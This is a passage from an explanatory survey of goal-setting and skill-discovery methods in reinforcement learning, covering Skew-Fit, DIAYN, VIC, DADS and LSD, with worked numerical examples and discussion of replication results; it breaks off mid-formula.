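| Middle | 0.15 | 2.58 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Far | 0.05 | 4.47 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Each place's new share is its share of visits multiplied by its weight, rescaled so that the new shares add up to 1. With α = −0.5, the entropy rises from 0.88 to 1.36 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three places. If the agent then reaches its goals in these proportions, a second round gives shares of about 0.46, 0.30 and 0.23. With α = −1, the weights cancel the differences between the shares, so a single round makes the distribution uniform.

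The slower setting, α = −0.5, is safer when the model is wrong. If the model mistakenly gave the far place a density of 0.01 and the middle place 0.19, the far place would receive 74 per cent of the goals with α = −1, but only 29 per cent with α = −0.5. The VAE's densities are especially unreliable early in training, so on the image tasks Pong and colleagues trained it without weighting for the first 5,000 steps.

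Reweighting cannot add a place that the agent has never visited, because that place's share of the data is zero and multiplying zero by any weight gives zero. The agent reaches new places by missing its goals, by taking random actions, and by pursuing goals that the model generates slightly beyond its data.

### When the goals become uniform

Pong and colleagues prove that the goal distribution approaches the uniform one under certain conditions. The core of their argument is that if every round raises the entropy unless the distribution is already uniform, and the result of a round varies continuously with its input, then the entropy rises to that of the uniform distribution from any starting distribution.

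They then have to show that a round does raise the entropy. Write p for the density of the states the agent actually visits and q for the model's estimate. The rate at which the entropy of the skewed sample changes with α, at α = 0, is

−Cov[log p, log q],

where the covariance is positive if the model tends to assign higher densities to the states that the agent visits more often. In that case, moving α slightly below zero increases the entropy. The model need not be accurate, as long as the two log densities are positively correlated.

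The proof also requires that the agent have some chance of visiting every valid state. Pong and colleagues suggest that occasional random actions can ensure this, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. They assume that the visited states have at least as much entropy as the goals, because otherwise a policy could ignore even varied goals and stay in one place. They also let the number of samples in each round go to infinity.

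The entropy assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A robot that cannot yet walk ends up near its starting point whatever goal it sets, so the assumption fails early in training, when exploration matters most. The theorem is therefore best read as being about setting goals for an agent that is already fairly good at reaching them.

The theorem also leaves the choice of α open. It guarantees that some range below zero works but does not give the range's width. In the simple case of exact densities, Pong and colleagues prove convergence for values from −1 up to 0. In their experiments they used −1/2 for doors, −1 for pushing and picking up, and −2.5 for a walking robot. In the three-place example, −2.5 would put 83 per cent of the goals in the far place and reduce the entropy to 0.73 bits. The walking robot's densities were only estimates, so this may not have happened there, but the theorem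 does not explain why −2.5 worked.

### From four rooms to a real door

The first experiment isolates goal setting by giving the agent a nearly perfect policy. The agent is a point on a flat map of four rooms, and it lands almost exactly where it aims, so it cannot discover distant rooms by accident and has to set goals farther and farther away. With α = 0, which switches the weighting off, the goals stayed mostly near the start, while with α = −1 they soon covered all four rooms almost evenly.

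A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", then had to learn to walk through a labyrinth while setting its own goals. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with five other methods, including one that picks goals of suitable difficulty and one that rewards novelty. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The ant had to discover where the walls were. Its observations contain 29 numbers, including its joint angles and velocities, but the designers defined a goal as just two numbers, its position on the floor, so the ant could never set a posture as a goal.

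Skew-Fit beat RIG and the other methods on three simulated tasks with camera images, in which an arm had to open a door, push a puck or pick up an object. The picking task shows best how it works. Under most other methods, the arm lifted the object at a nearly constant rate throughout training. With Skew-Fit, a few early lifts led the agent to set more goals with the object in the air, and the arm lifted it more and more often. Pong and colleagues trained the VAE from scratch during practice for both RIG and Skew-Fit, so the comparison is a fair test of the two ways of setting goals, but it does not show RIG at its best.

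The researchers also trained a physical arm to open a door, with no human goals or rewards during training. Plain RIG began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, the arm opened it occasionally after three hours and reached roughly 95 per cent of the goals after about five and a half. The experimenters judged success by eye, on five goals at a time, and trained one agent with each method. This is good evidence that Skew-Fit can work on a real robot, but one run of each method gives little evidence of how large the advantage usually is.

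### Later work on covering the state space

In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) tested Skew-Fit on harder problems and found it unstable. Using only images, their agents had to explore four mazes or free an arm from between brick walls. RIG never got beyond a small part of each environment, while Skew-Fit often did, but not reliably.

Castanet and colleagues explain the instability by showing that Skew-Fit is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on its data reweighted to be as hard as possible. For a VAE, the hardest images are those it assigns the lowest probability, and the resulting weights are Skew-Fit's. These weights can change abruptly when the VAE changes slightly. In their method, DRAG, a second network learns the weights slowly, so that similar images get similar weights. DRAG reached more of the test goals than either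 earlier method. It drew its goals from the VAE's standard bell curve, and adding a rule that favoured rare goals did not improve the results. When the VAE learns from evenly weighted images, the goals drawn from its latent space seem to be diverse already.

A different problem is that a rare state may be rare because the agent cannot get there. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, give the example of an agent that starts each attempt in one of two sealed rooms, and in the second room only seldom. The least visited places are in the second room, so an agent that starts in the first and seeks rarity picks goals beyond a wall. Skew-Fit's theorem excludes such cases by assumption. Yang and colleagues instead score each candidate goal g from the current state s by

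V(s, g) / n(g),

where n(g) counts the visits near g and V is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach it. With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away with 100 visits scores 0.009, a goal 100 steps away with 5 visits scores 0.073, and a goal behind a wall scores 0.

Yang and colleagues used two simulated grids where they knew which goals were reachable. With V included, the agent chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as it did with novelty alone. Across most of their environments, SUN covered 86 per cent of the goal space on average over training, compared with 79 and 74 per cent for two recent methods and 40 per cent for random exploration. They did not run Skew-Fit itself. SUN could not simply replace Skew-Fit, because it relies on counts, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge are useless for camera images, where almost every observation is unique.

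Maximum-entropy exploration is also still used without self-set goals. *SEMDICE* (2025) trains a single policy to visit all states equally, to prepare it for tasks not yet specified. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) aims at coverage more directly, and its agent keeps returning to regions it has found while looking for new ones.

### What the agent discovers and what the objective fixes

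Skew-Fit gives the agent a real part in forming its goal space, since the agent discovers which images are possible through its own attempts. But the convergence theorem holds from any starting distribution, so the agent's history makes no difference in the limit. Suppose two agents with the same sensors start at opposite ends of a building and explore it in different orders. If the theorem's conditions hold, both end up setting the same goals in the same proportions. The building and the sensors determine which goals are available, and the objective determines how often the agent picks each one.

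In practice, training stops long before the limit, so agents keep traces of their history. The growing number of lifts in the picking task is one such trace. It is some evidence of control, since what the arm did changed what it aimed for next. However, the agent gave images of lifts more weight because they were rare, and it would have done the same if the object had been knocked into the air by accident. Under the objective, any lasting preference for one kind of state is an error, which the next round of weighting tends to correct.

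Even coverage is also only one of many possible targets. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, describe a family of objectives for exploration in which each combination of state and action has a weight μ that expresses its importance. In the simplest member of the family, the agent maximises

Σ μ log d,

where d is the share of its time that it spends on each combination. If μ is three times as high for one combination as for another, the best policy spends three times as long on it, provided the environment allows this. Other members of the family put more emphasis on whatever the agent has covered worst. The weights stay fixed while the agent learns, and Gu and colleagues observe that most existing work builds in one objective, usually entropy. Pong and colleagues themselves departed from even coverage when they tested the picking task. They put the object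 in the air in three quarters of the test goals, presumably because lifting was the ability they cared about.

### Uniform coverage depends on the coordinates

Even if goals should be uniform, we still have to choose what they should be uniform over. Suppose x is the angle of a door, scaled so that 0 is closed and 1 is fully open. If goals are uniform over x, half of them leave the door less than half open. If they are uniform over y = x² instead, only a quarter do, because an angle below 0.5 corresponds to y below 0.25. Each distribution has maximum entropy in its own coordinate, although both describe goals for the same door.

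Philosophers know this as a form of Bertrand's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) has a version in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if side length is uniform, 1/4 if the area of a face is, and 1/8 if volume is. The mathematical reason is that the entropy of a continuous quantity changes with its description. For a smooth one-to-one change of coordinates y = f(x),

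H(Y) = H(X) + E[log |f′(X)|],

and the extra term is larger for distributions concentrated where f stretches the scale. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) draws the consequence that one must first decide which intervals count as equal, and only then does maximising entropy have a definite meaning.

The problem also arises with discrete outcomes. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) gives an example in which one person distinguishes three outcomes and gives each a probability of 1/3, while another cannot tell the second from the third and gives the first a probability of 1/2. A robot whose camera cannot distinguish two positions of a switch would treat them as one goal and practise them half as often. Grünwald adds that this dependence on how the outcomes are described is troubling only when no description is the natural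 one. For the ant, even coverage of the floor is a natural choice, though the designers chose it.

With camera images there is no such obvious choice. A door that swings across the camera's view changes more of the image per degree of rotation than one that swings towards the camera. Goals spread evenly over distinguishable images should therefore cluster at the angles where the image changes fastest. Moving the camera could then change which angles the robot practises most.

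If the agent also learned its coordinates by maximising entropy, it could reach the maximum without visiting anywhere new. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Entropic Exploration*, object that the theory behind Skew-Fit and similar methods ignores the geometry that the density model implies, and they define an entropy that depends on an explicit measure of how similar two states are. When they tried learning this measure by maximising the same entropy on a simple distribution with two peaks, the network stretched the scale until the distribution looked uniform.

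Guo and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that keeps consecutive states close together, so that the distance between two states roughly reflects the number of steps between them. These distances depend more on the agent's body and surroundings than on the camera's position, which makes them a less arbitrary basis for even coverage. But Guo and colleagues had to add the rule that distance should reflect steps themselves, because it doesn't follow from entropy.

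## How does DIAYN discover skills without a task reward?

RIG and Skew-Fit give an agent goals as images or latent codes and score it by how close it comes to them. DIAYN, introduced in *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), instead gives the agent an arbitrary label at the start of each attempt, such as a number from 1 to 50. The agent earns reward if an observer who sees only the states it visits could tell which label it received. The labels mean nothing at first, but after training a simulated robot may run forwards when given one label and do a backflip when given another.

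Eysenbach and colleagues meant this as a first stage of training, so that the agent would have useful behaviours ready when somebody gave it a task. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents their objective as a standard form of skill discovery.

### The label and the discriminator

The policy in DIAYN takes the label z as an extra input, so it has the form π(a | s, z). The program draws z uniformly at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. A skill is the behaviour that the policy produces for one value of z.

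A second network, the discriminator, acts as the observer. It takes a single state s and assigns each label z a probability q(z | s). After each attempt, training adjusts the discriminator to give the true label a higher probability, and the policy to visit states where that label is easier to guess. Because both networks are trained to make the correct guess more likely, Eysenbach and colleagues describe the training as a cooperative game. They expect it to avoid many of the instabilities of methods that train two networks against each other.

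The discriminator receives states but not actions. If a robot arm grips a cup more or less firmly without moving it, an outside observer cannot see the difference, so the two grips should not count as two skills.

Eysenbach and colleagues also want each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Without this randomness, the discriminator could tell two skills apart by a tiny difference in the states they visit. But if both act somewhat randomly and stay close together, they will keep straying into each other's states and the discriminator will confuse them, so they have to move apart to remain recognisable.

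### From three requirements to one objective

In symbols, with S for states, A for actions and Z for skills, DIAYN maximises

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

The first term is the mutual information between skills and states. (Eysenbach and colleagues once write it as I(A;Z) in their prose, but their formula has I(S;Z), and their argument is about states.) The second is the randomness of the actions pooled across all skills. The last term subtracts whatever the actions reveal about the skill beyond what the state reveals.

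The first term is H(Z) − H(Z|S), as in the example of the two rooms, and the last term expands in the same way:

I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z).

Substituting both makes H(A|S) cancel, which leaves

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

DIAYN keeps H(Z) at its maximum by giving all labels equal probability. Lowering H(Z|S) makes the skill easy to infer from the state, and raising H(A|S,Z) makes each skill's actions more random. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the same objective as H(S) − H(S|Z) + H(A|S,Z). The first two terms are Skew-Fit's mutual information with the label in place of the goal. Unlike a goal image, which already specifies what counts as success, a label acquires its meaning only through training.

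Computing H(Z|S) exactly would require the true probability p(z | s) of each skill given a state, and hence a sum over all skills and states. DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate instead. The error this introduces always has the same sign, because

E[log p(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s)] + E[D(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))],

and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D is never negative. The left-hand side is −H(Z|S), so

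F ≥ H(A|S,Z) + E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. A more accurate discriminator brings the bound closer to the true mutual information, and changes in the policy can also raise the bound. Suppose there are two skills, and each state allows an observer to be 90 per cent sure which skill is in use. The mutual information is then 0.37 in natural logarithms. If the discriminator gives the likelier skill a probability of only 60 per cent, the bound is 0.14, which underestimates how distinguishable the skills are.

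### The reward for two skills

The bound leads directly to a reward for each step,

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

and the learning algorithm handles the entropy of the actions separately, with a weight of 0.1 in the experiments. With two equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.5, which gives the following values.

| Probability the discriminator gives the true skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
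| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

With two skills, the reward is zero when the discriminator is at chance and reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, when the discriminator is certain and correct. If the discriminator assigns 90 per cent probability to one skill and is right nine times in ten, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37. This is the 0.53 bits from the example of the robot that ended in the wrong room one time in ten, converted to natural logarithms. With 50 skills, the maximum rises to log 50, or about 3.9.

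Since p(z) never changes, subtracting log p(z) only adds a constant to the reward at every step. The constant matters when an attempt can end early. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, so the agent would do best to end the attempt quickly. With it, the reward is at least zero whenever the discriminator does no worse than chance, so longer attempts bring more reward. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can drop the constant for tasks where finishing quickly is desirable, though this choice adds a little task knowledge to a method that has no task reward.

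### Two skills on a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues work out which skills the objective favours in a simple world, an N by N grid where the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent has two skills, one that wanders over the top half of the grid and one that wanders over the bottom half. The skill can always be identified from the agent's square, so H(Z|S) is 0. H(Z) is log 2, the maximum for two skills. No pair of skills can score higher, ignoring the randomness of the actions.

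Dividing the grid into left and right halves would work equally well. Neither the objective nor the grid favours one division over the other, so the choice would depend on accidents of training, such as the networks' initial weights. Eysenbach and colleagues report that on the larger tasks, different random starts made little noticeable difference to the skills.

The entropy of the actions complicates the result slightly. In the interior of its half, a skill can choose all four moves equally often, which gives an entropy of log 4. On a square beside the border it has to avoid the move that would take it across, and the proof puts the entropy there at three quarters of log 4. (Three equally likely moves would give 79 per cent, which does not affect the conclusion.) A share 2/N of each half's squares lies on the border, so the average entropy is

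log 4 × (1 − 1/(2N)).

For a ten-by-ten grid, this is 5 per cent below the highest conceivable value, and the gap shrinks as the grid grows.

The direction of the border matters when two skills again split the grid equally but the grid is oblong, say 4 by 10 squares. If the border runs across the short side, 4 of the 20 squares in each half lie beside it, and the average entropy is 1.32. If it runs along the long side, 10 of the 20 do, and the entropy is 1.21. The objective is therefore higher with the shorter border. For the same reason, it is higher when the border is at a doorway between two rooms. The layout of the building and the entropy term together make this the better division, even though no designer told the agent to treat rooms as units. At the weight of 0.1 used in the experiments, the advantage in the oblong grid is only about 0.01, so a real training run might not find the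 shorter border.

Eysenbach and colleagues call the even division the unique optimum, but their proof does not establish this. Without the entropy term, two skills that each stay on a different square also score log 2. *CIC* (2022) gives an example in which four skills reach the maximum by visiting only four neighbouring squares out of a hundred. Later objectives try to remove this weakness.

### Running, hopping and walking in curves

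In the first tests, the agent was a point that moved freely in a box, and its six skills spread out from the centre in different directions. In another test, the agent started in a narrow hallway, where all skills had to pass through the same places. It still learned to leave the hallway and spread out in the room beyond, because the reward it collected there made up for the steps in the hallway, where the discriminator could not tell the skills apart.

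Eysenbach and colleagues then ran DIAYN on three common benchmark bodies, all simulated. The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, the hopper has one leg, and the ant has four. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. The ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

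Eysenbach and colleagues tested how useful the skills were by scoring them after training with each benchmark's own reward function, which mainly rewards moving forwards. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained directly on that reward usually reach between 1,000 and 3,000. The ant did worse, and none of its learned skills beat the score of about 1,000 that an ant gets for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores that much because the benchmark gives a bonus for surviving and a penalty for effort.

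Skills can also be a starting point for further training. Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each benchmark and trained it on the benchmark's reward. On all three bodies, the skill improved faster than a policy that started from random weights. They did not count the steps spent discovering the skills, so the comparison is fair only if practice without a task takes few resources or if the same skills serve many tasks.

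Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, could reproduce only part of these results. Using the original settings, they obtained varied and useful skills on the hopper and two simpler control problems, but not on the half-cheetah or the ant. None of the half-cheetah's 50 skills made it move about. Instead, each skill froze the body in a different pose, sometimes on its back. The discriminator could still tell the poses apart, so the training had succeeded by its own objective.

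Their explanation, which builds on earlier work by Aubret and others, is that an attempt with the hopper ends as soon as it falls over. Bodies that have just fallen look much alike, so the skills have to keep the hopper upright to be distinguishable. The half-cheetah can lie on its back until time runs out and still collect the full reward. If this is right, some of the hopper's impressive behaviour comes from a rule about when attempts end that somebody wrote into the simulation before DIAYN existed. The failed replication shows that the objective does not reliably produce running, though the original half-cheetah may still have run, since small differences in code can matter a great deal in this field.

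### Hurdles, waypoints and a handstand

For harder tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues added a second policy that learns from an ordinary task reward which skill to use next. It chooses a new skill every 10 steps for the half-cheetah and every 100 for the ant.

The half-cheetah had to get over hurdles a quarter of a metre high, placed three metres apart. The ant had to visit five waypoints at the corners of a square in a fixed order, earning one point each time it came within half a metre of the right one. An agent that starts from single joint movements may never reach the first waypoint by chance, and would then receive no reward to learn from. On both tasks, the agent that combined skills did better than two standard learning algorithms and a method that rewards exploration. The agent discovered the skills, but the experimenters' reward determined which ones it used and in what order.

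The discriminator can also find a skill that matches a demonstration. Given a sequence of states from an expert, without the expert's actions, it picks the skill

ẑ = argmax_z Πₜ q(z|sₜ),

which is the one with the highest product of probabilities over the sequence. Suppose the sequence has three states, and the discriminator gives skill A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and skill B the remaining 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The products are 0.288 and 0.012, so it picks A, although the last state alone points to B.

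With this method the half-cheetah imitated an expert that stood upright, one that flipped and one that fell on its face, but it failed to imitate a handstand. The agent doesn't practise further during imitation, so it can succeed only if it has already learned a skill close to the demonstration, and it may not have learned one close to a handstand. In a larger test of 600 imitation tasks on simpler problems, agents with 50 skills followed the demonstrations more closely than agents with five, which suggests that having more skills helps. However, the experts in that test were other agents trained with DIAYN, whose behaviour was probably easier to match than a human's would be.

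### When the agent also learns which skills to practise

DIAYN's designers decided how often the agent practises each skill, whereas an earlier method, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), left that to training. VIC was designed to discover everything an agent can reliably bring about from a given starting state. Like DIAYN, it maximises mutual information, but between the skill and the state in which it ends, ignoring the states along the way. In the general form of the algorithm, a skill that earns a high reward also becomes more likely to be chosen again.

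Letting the probabilities vary is useful because it can raise the mutual information. Gregor and colleagues imagine three skills, one that always leads to a first state and two that always lead to a second, so the agent has only two distinct options. If it picks each skill a third of the time, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If it picks the first skill half the time and divides the rest between the other two, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) uses a similar case, with three skills and two states, to prove that removing a skill can raise the mutual information when the remaining ones have to be equally likely.

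Gregor and colleagues kept the skills' probabilities equal in their own first demonstration, on a grid where random pushes disturbed the agent's movements. The agent learned 30 skills that reached different parts of the grid. The method was hard to get working with neural networks, and it also discouraged exploration. When the agent reached a new state, the network that guesses the skill could not yet recognise which skill was in use there, so the agent received little reward and had no reason to return.

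A second version of VIC therefore dropped the separate labels and treated the actions themselves as the choices to be inferred from the outcome. In one test, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits. It could change which digits appeared, but the handwriting varied at random, and nobody told the agent which images showed the same digit. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 combinations of digits the agent could control. By the algorithm's own estimate, the agent learned to produce 99.5 distinguishable outcomes.

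To test the effect of learning the probabilities, Eysenbach and colleagues built the feature into DIAYN. This isolates the feature well, although the result is not quite VIC as Gregor and colleagues described it. The program updates the distribution by the rule

p(z) ∝ exp(E[log q(z|s)]),

so skills that the discriminator recognises easily become more frequent. If the average in the exponent is log 0.9 for one skill and log 0.6 for another, the new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. To measure the spread, Eysenbach and colleagues use the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), which is 50 when the agent uses 50 skills equally often and 2 when it divides its time between two of them. With learned probabilities it fell by about a factor of ten.

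When the distribution over skills is learned, a skill that is easy to recognise early on gets more practice and becomes easier still to recognise, while neglected skills have no chance to improve. "Diversity Is All You Need" describes this as a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that accumulate. DIAYN prevents it by fixing the distribution, so that the agent keeps practising every skill, however poor it is.

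Some narrowing would occur even without this circle. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that if an algorithm can freely choose the probability of using each skill, the best solution gives zero probability to any skill whose states are closer to the overall average than another's. Suppose one skill always goes to the left room, a second always goes to the right, and a third goes to either with equal chance. Using all three equally gives 0.67 bits of mutual information between skill and room, and dropping the third gives 1 bit. Dropping it makes sense if the skills are finished, since it adds nothing recognisable. But during training the third skill may only be unfinished, and once its probability reaches zero, it will stay there.

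So the collapse results partly from the objective itself and partly from applying it too early. Gregor and colleagues make the related point that an agent should seek the states where it will have the most control after learning, rather than those where it has the most now. VIC's rule for choosing skills doesn't account for this future control.

### What the agent gains from more choice

Under Colas and colleagues' scheme, a version of DIAYN that learns its skill probabilities is more autonomous than the original because it learns one more component of its goal space. But this version ended up with a much smaller repertoire of skills, so the number of learned components is a poor guide to how much an agent contributes to its goals. The designers chose the update rule that produced the learned probabilities, just as they chose the equal probabilities that replaced it, and nothing in the agent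 assessed whether a neglected skill should get more practice.

Letting an agent choose what to practise can work. *End-to-end learning of reusable skills through intrinsic motivation* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a few broad skills and splits a skill into finer ones once the discriminator recognises them with an average probability of about 0.9. Another policy chooses which skills to refine according to the reward they bring. At first, the discriminators stopped recognising skills that the agent no longer practised. Aubret and colleagues solved this by storing each skill's experience separately and training the discriminators on equal amounts from each. The agent could then concentrate on some skills without losing others. In one test, it refined its skills mainly in the part of a grid where the experimenters had placed a reward, so they still directed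 its choices.

Božić and colleagues suspect that keeping the skill distribution fixed contributed to their half-cheetah's failure. If the agent had switched skills during an attempt, any skill that started with the body stuck on its back would have been hard to distinguish from the others and would have earned little reward. This would have given the agent an incentive to avoid such positions. The explanation is plausible but untested, and VIC's difficulties with neural networks suggest that the remedy might be hard to apply.

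*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed distribution over skills need not restrict the agent, although equal probabilities can be suboptimal when the number of skills is finite. In its example, one skill always leads to the same state, and another leads elsewhere only half the time. The agent does best to choose the unreliable skill 40 per cent of the time, which yields 0.322 bits of mutual information between skill and state. Equal use yields 0.311 bits, about 3 per cent less.

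They then prove that the loss disappears if z is a continuous number, even with a fixed uniform distribution. If z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the policy can behave one way when z is below 0.6 and another way otherwise, so the first behaviour occurs 60 per cent of the time. Training the policy therefore determines how often each behaviour occurs, even though the designers fixed the distribution of z and the agent cannot change it. However, *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) reports that DIAYN's designers noted that continuous labels made it perform worse.

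### What the discriminator can see

An ant with 111 numbers in its observations can make its skills distinguishable in a vast number of ways, many of them useless for getting anywhere. It might hold a different leg in the air for each label. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore offer designers the option of showing the discriminator only part of the state, or some function f of it. The agent then maximises

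E[log q(z|f(s))],

while the policy can still use the full state to control the body. In the waypoint task, f gave only the ant's centre of mass. Two skills that differed in the position of a leg but left the body in the same place now looked identical, so the only way to earn reward was to move the body to different places. The ant performed better at the waypoints with this restriction than without it. Eysenbach and colleagues used it in no other experiment, and they describe it openly as a way to add supervision when it is available.

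Later researchers relied more heavily on restricting the discriminator's input. *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere* (2023) gives all its discriminators only the ant's horizontal position, on the grounds that DIAYN had not learned skills that varied in position without this restriction. That claim is slightly stronger than what Eysenbach and colleagues reported, since their unrestricted ant did walk in various directions, but it fits the failed replication. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) includes a variant of DIAYN in which the discriminator receives only the ant's horizontal position and the policy receives everything else. According to Aubret and colleagues, one of the method's main limitations is the need to know in advance which features should vary.

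The function f determines which differences between outcomes count, just as φ did when it reduced the arm's state to the position of a ball. The ant's training still settles the particular behaviours, such as which label means walking left and which means walking right. But a designer who restricts the discriminator to the centre of mass has decided that the skills will differ in where the ant goes, and the ant's experience cannot change that decision. Leaving the discriminator unrestricted is also a choice, because it treats every number from the sensors as equally worth varying.

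*Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) replaces the hand-picked f with one learned from recordings of an expert. The learned f reduces the state to the features that matter in the expert's behaviour, but the agent doesn't copy the expert. A designer no longer has to name the relevant features, though someone still has to decide whose behaviour to record.

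## Why did later methods change the objective of skill discovery?

DIAYN rewards an agent for skills that a discriminator can tell apart, however small the differences. A four-legged robot that holds one leg at 50 slightly different angles can therefore score about as well as one that walks in 50 directions. Researchers who wanted skills like walking replaced the objective, first with one that favours predictable skills and later with ones that favour distance.

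### Skills that differ only in posture

*Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (Meier and Mujika, 2022) measures how much a robot's speed along one axis reveals about which skill it is using, calculated as the mutual information between skill and speed. The measurement uses only the second half of each attempt because the starting state reveals nothing about the skill. The table gives averages over ten runs. The figures for DIAYN and DADS, another method based on mutual information, come from an earlier benchmark.

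| Method | What the method distinguishes skills by | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | Full observation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DADS | Full observation | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| DIAYN | Horizontal velocity only | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Neural reward functions | Full observation | 1.33 | 1.29 |

Restricting the discriminator's input again helped DIAYN, sometimes enough to beat Meier and Mujika's method, neural reward functions. On the half-cheetah, DIAYN scored 1.82 when its discriminator received only the hand-picked velocities, while neural reward functions scored 1.40.

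This measure covers only differences in speed, so 50 recognisable poses would score close to zero. The result is good evidence that DIAYN did not discover locomotion, but weaker evidence that it found no variety. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* uses a broader test that compares the first and last states of each attempt across every number in the observation. On the ant and the half-cheetah, the skills of DIAYN and DADS changed the state less than random actions did. When the half-cheetah had to use its skills to jump hurdles, both methods did worse after two million episodes of skill discovery than after 500,000.

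Later methods changed the objective because mutual information stays the same when the states are stretched or shrunk. Infinitely many sets of skills therefore maximise it, and training tends to find the easiest. For a legged robot, keeping still in a recognisable pose is usually easier than walking.

Meier and Mujika dropped the discriminator and gave each skill its own reward network. Once a policy can reach the states that the current network rewards, the program lowers the reward for those states, takes random actions from there, and raises the reward for any new states it finds. Each policy builds on the previous one, so the skills reach progressively farther. In a maze where a random walker would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner, the method reached it after roughly 40 skills. It also taught a simulated humanoid to run. Meier and Mujika used the benchmark's reward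 to pick the best of 50 skills, but not to train them. An algorithm trained directly on that reward needed 55 million steps on average to match the best skill.

### Skills with predictable results

DADS came out of a different complaint about DIAYN. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, DIAYN's skills could have unpredictable effects, which made it hard to carry out several in sequence. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, wanted an agent to plan with its skills, and for this it has to know roughly where each one leads. DADS therefore maximises the mutual information between the skill and the next state S′, given the current state:

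I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z).

The first term is large when the agent's skills lead to many different next states. The second is small when the next state is easy to predict for someone who knows the skill. Instead of a discriminator, DADS trains a network q(s′ | s, z) that predicts the next state, and its reward is

r = log q(s′|s,z) − log (average of q(s′|s,zᵢ) over randomly drawn skills zᵢ).

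Suppose there are two skills, and the network gives the next state a density of 0.8 under the current skill and 0.2 under the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the density were 0.8 under both skills, the reward would be 0, because the next state would be predictable but would not distinguish the skills.

After training, the agent can use q to simulate sequences of skills. Given a task, it picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first skill for a while and then plans again, all without further training. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version that makes better use of stored experience. It ran on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot, when most such work was still confined to simulation.

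Rewarding predictable skills still gives the agent an incentive to stand still, because a robot holding a pose is very easy to predict. On the ant, DADS discovered only poses unless its designers restricted the predicted state to the horizontal coordinates. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* objects that the agent then neglects behaviour unrelated to locomotion.

### Rewarding distance

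Some early methods rewarded distance. The agent in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) learns how far apart states are in time and tries to reach the most distant goal it can. Its skills took simulated robots farther from the start than DIAYN's did. The paper acknowledges that measuring how far the robot travels suits a method that maximises distance.

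Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery, or LSD, starts from the mutual-information objective and changes it in two places. Let z be a list of numbers drawn at random for each attempt, and let φ be a network that turns a state into a list of the same length. One version of the older objective makes the change in φ over an attempt match z. Write Δ for this change, φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The agent then maximises

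−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δᵀz − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The dot product Δᵀz is large when Δ is long and points the same way as z. The term −½‖Δ‖² removes any gain from making Δ longer than z. The last term does not depend on what the agent does.

Nothing in this formula ties the length of Δ to what happened in the world. If z is (1, 0) and the ant moves one leg by 0.1 units, φ can simply magnify the movement to (1, 0) and earn the maximum score. LSD drops the term that limits Δ and instead forbids φ to magnify:

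maximise E[Δᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

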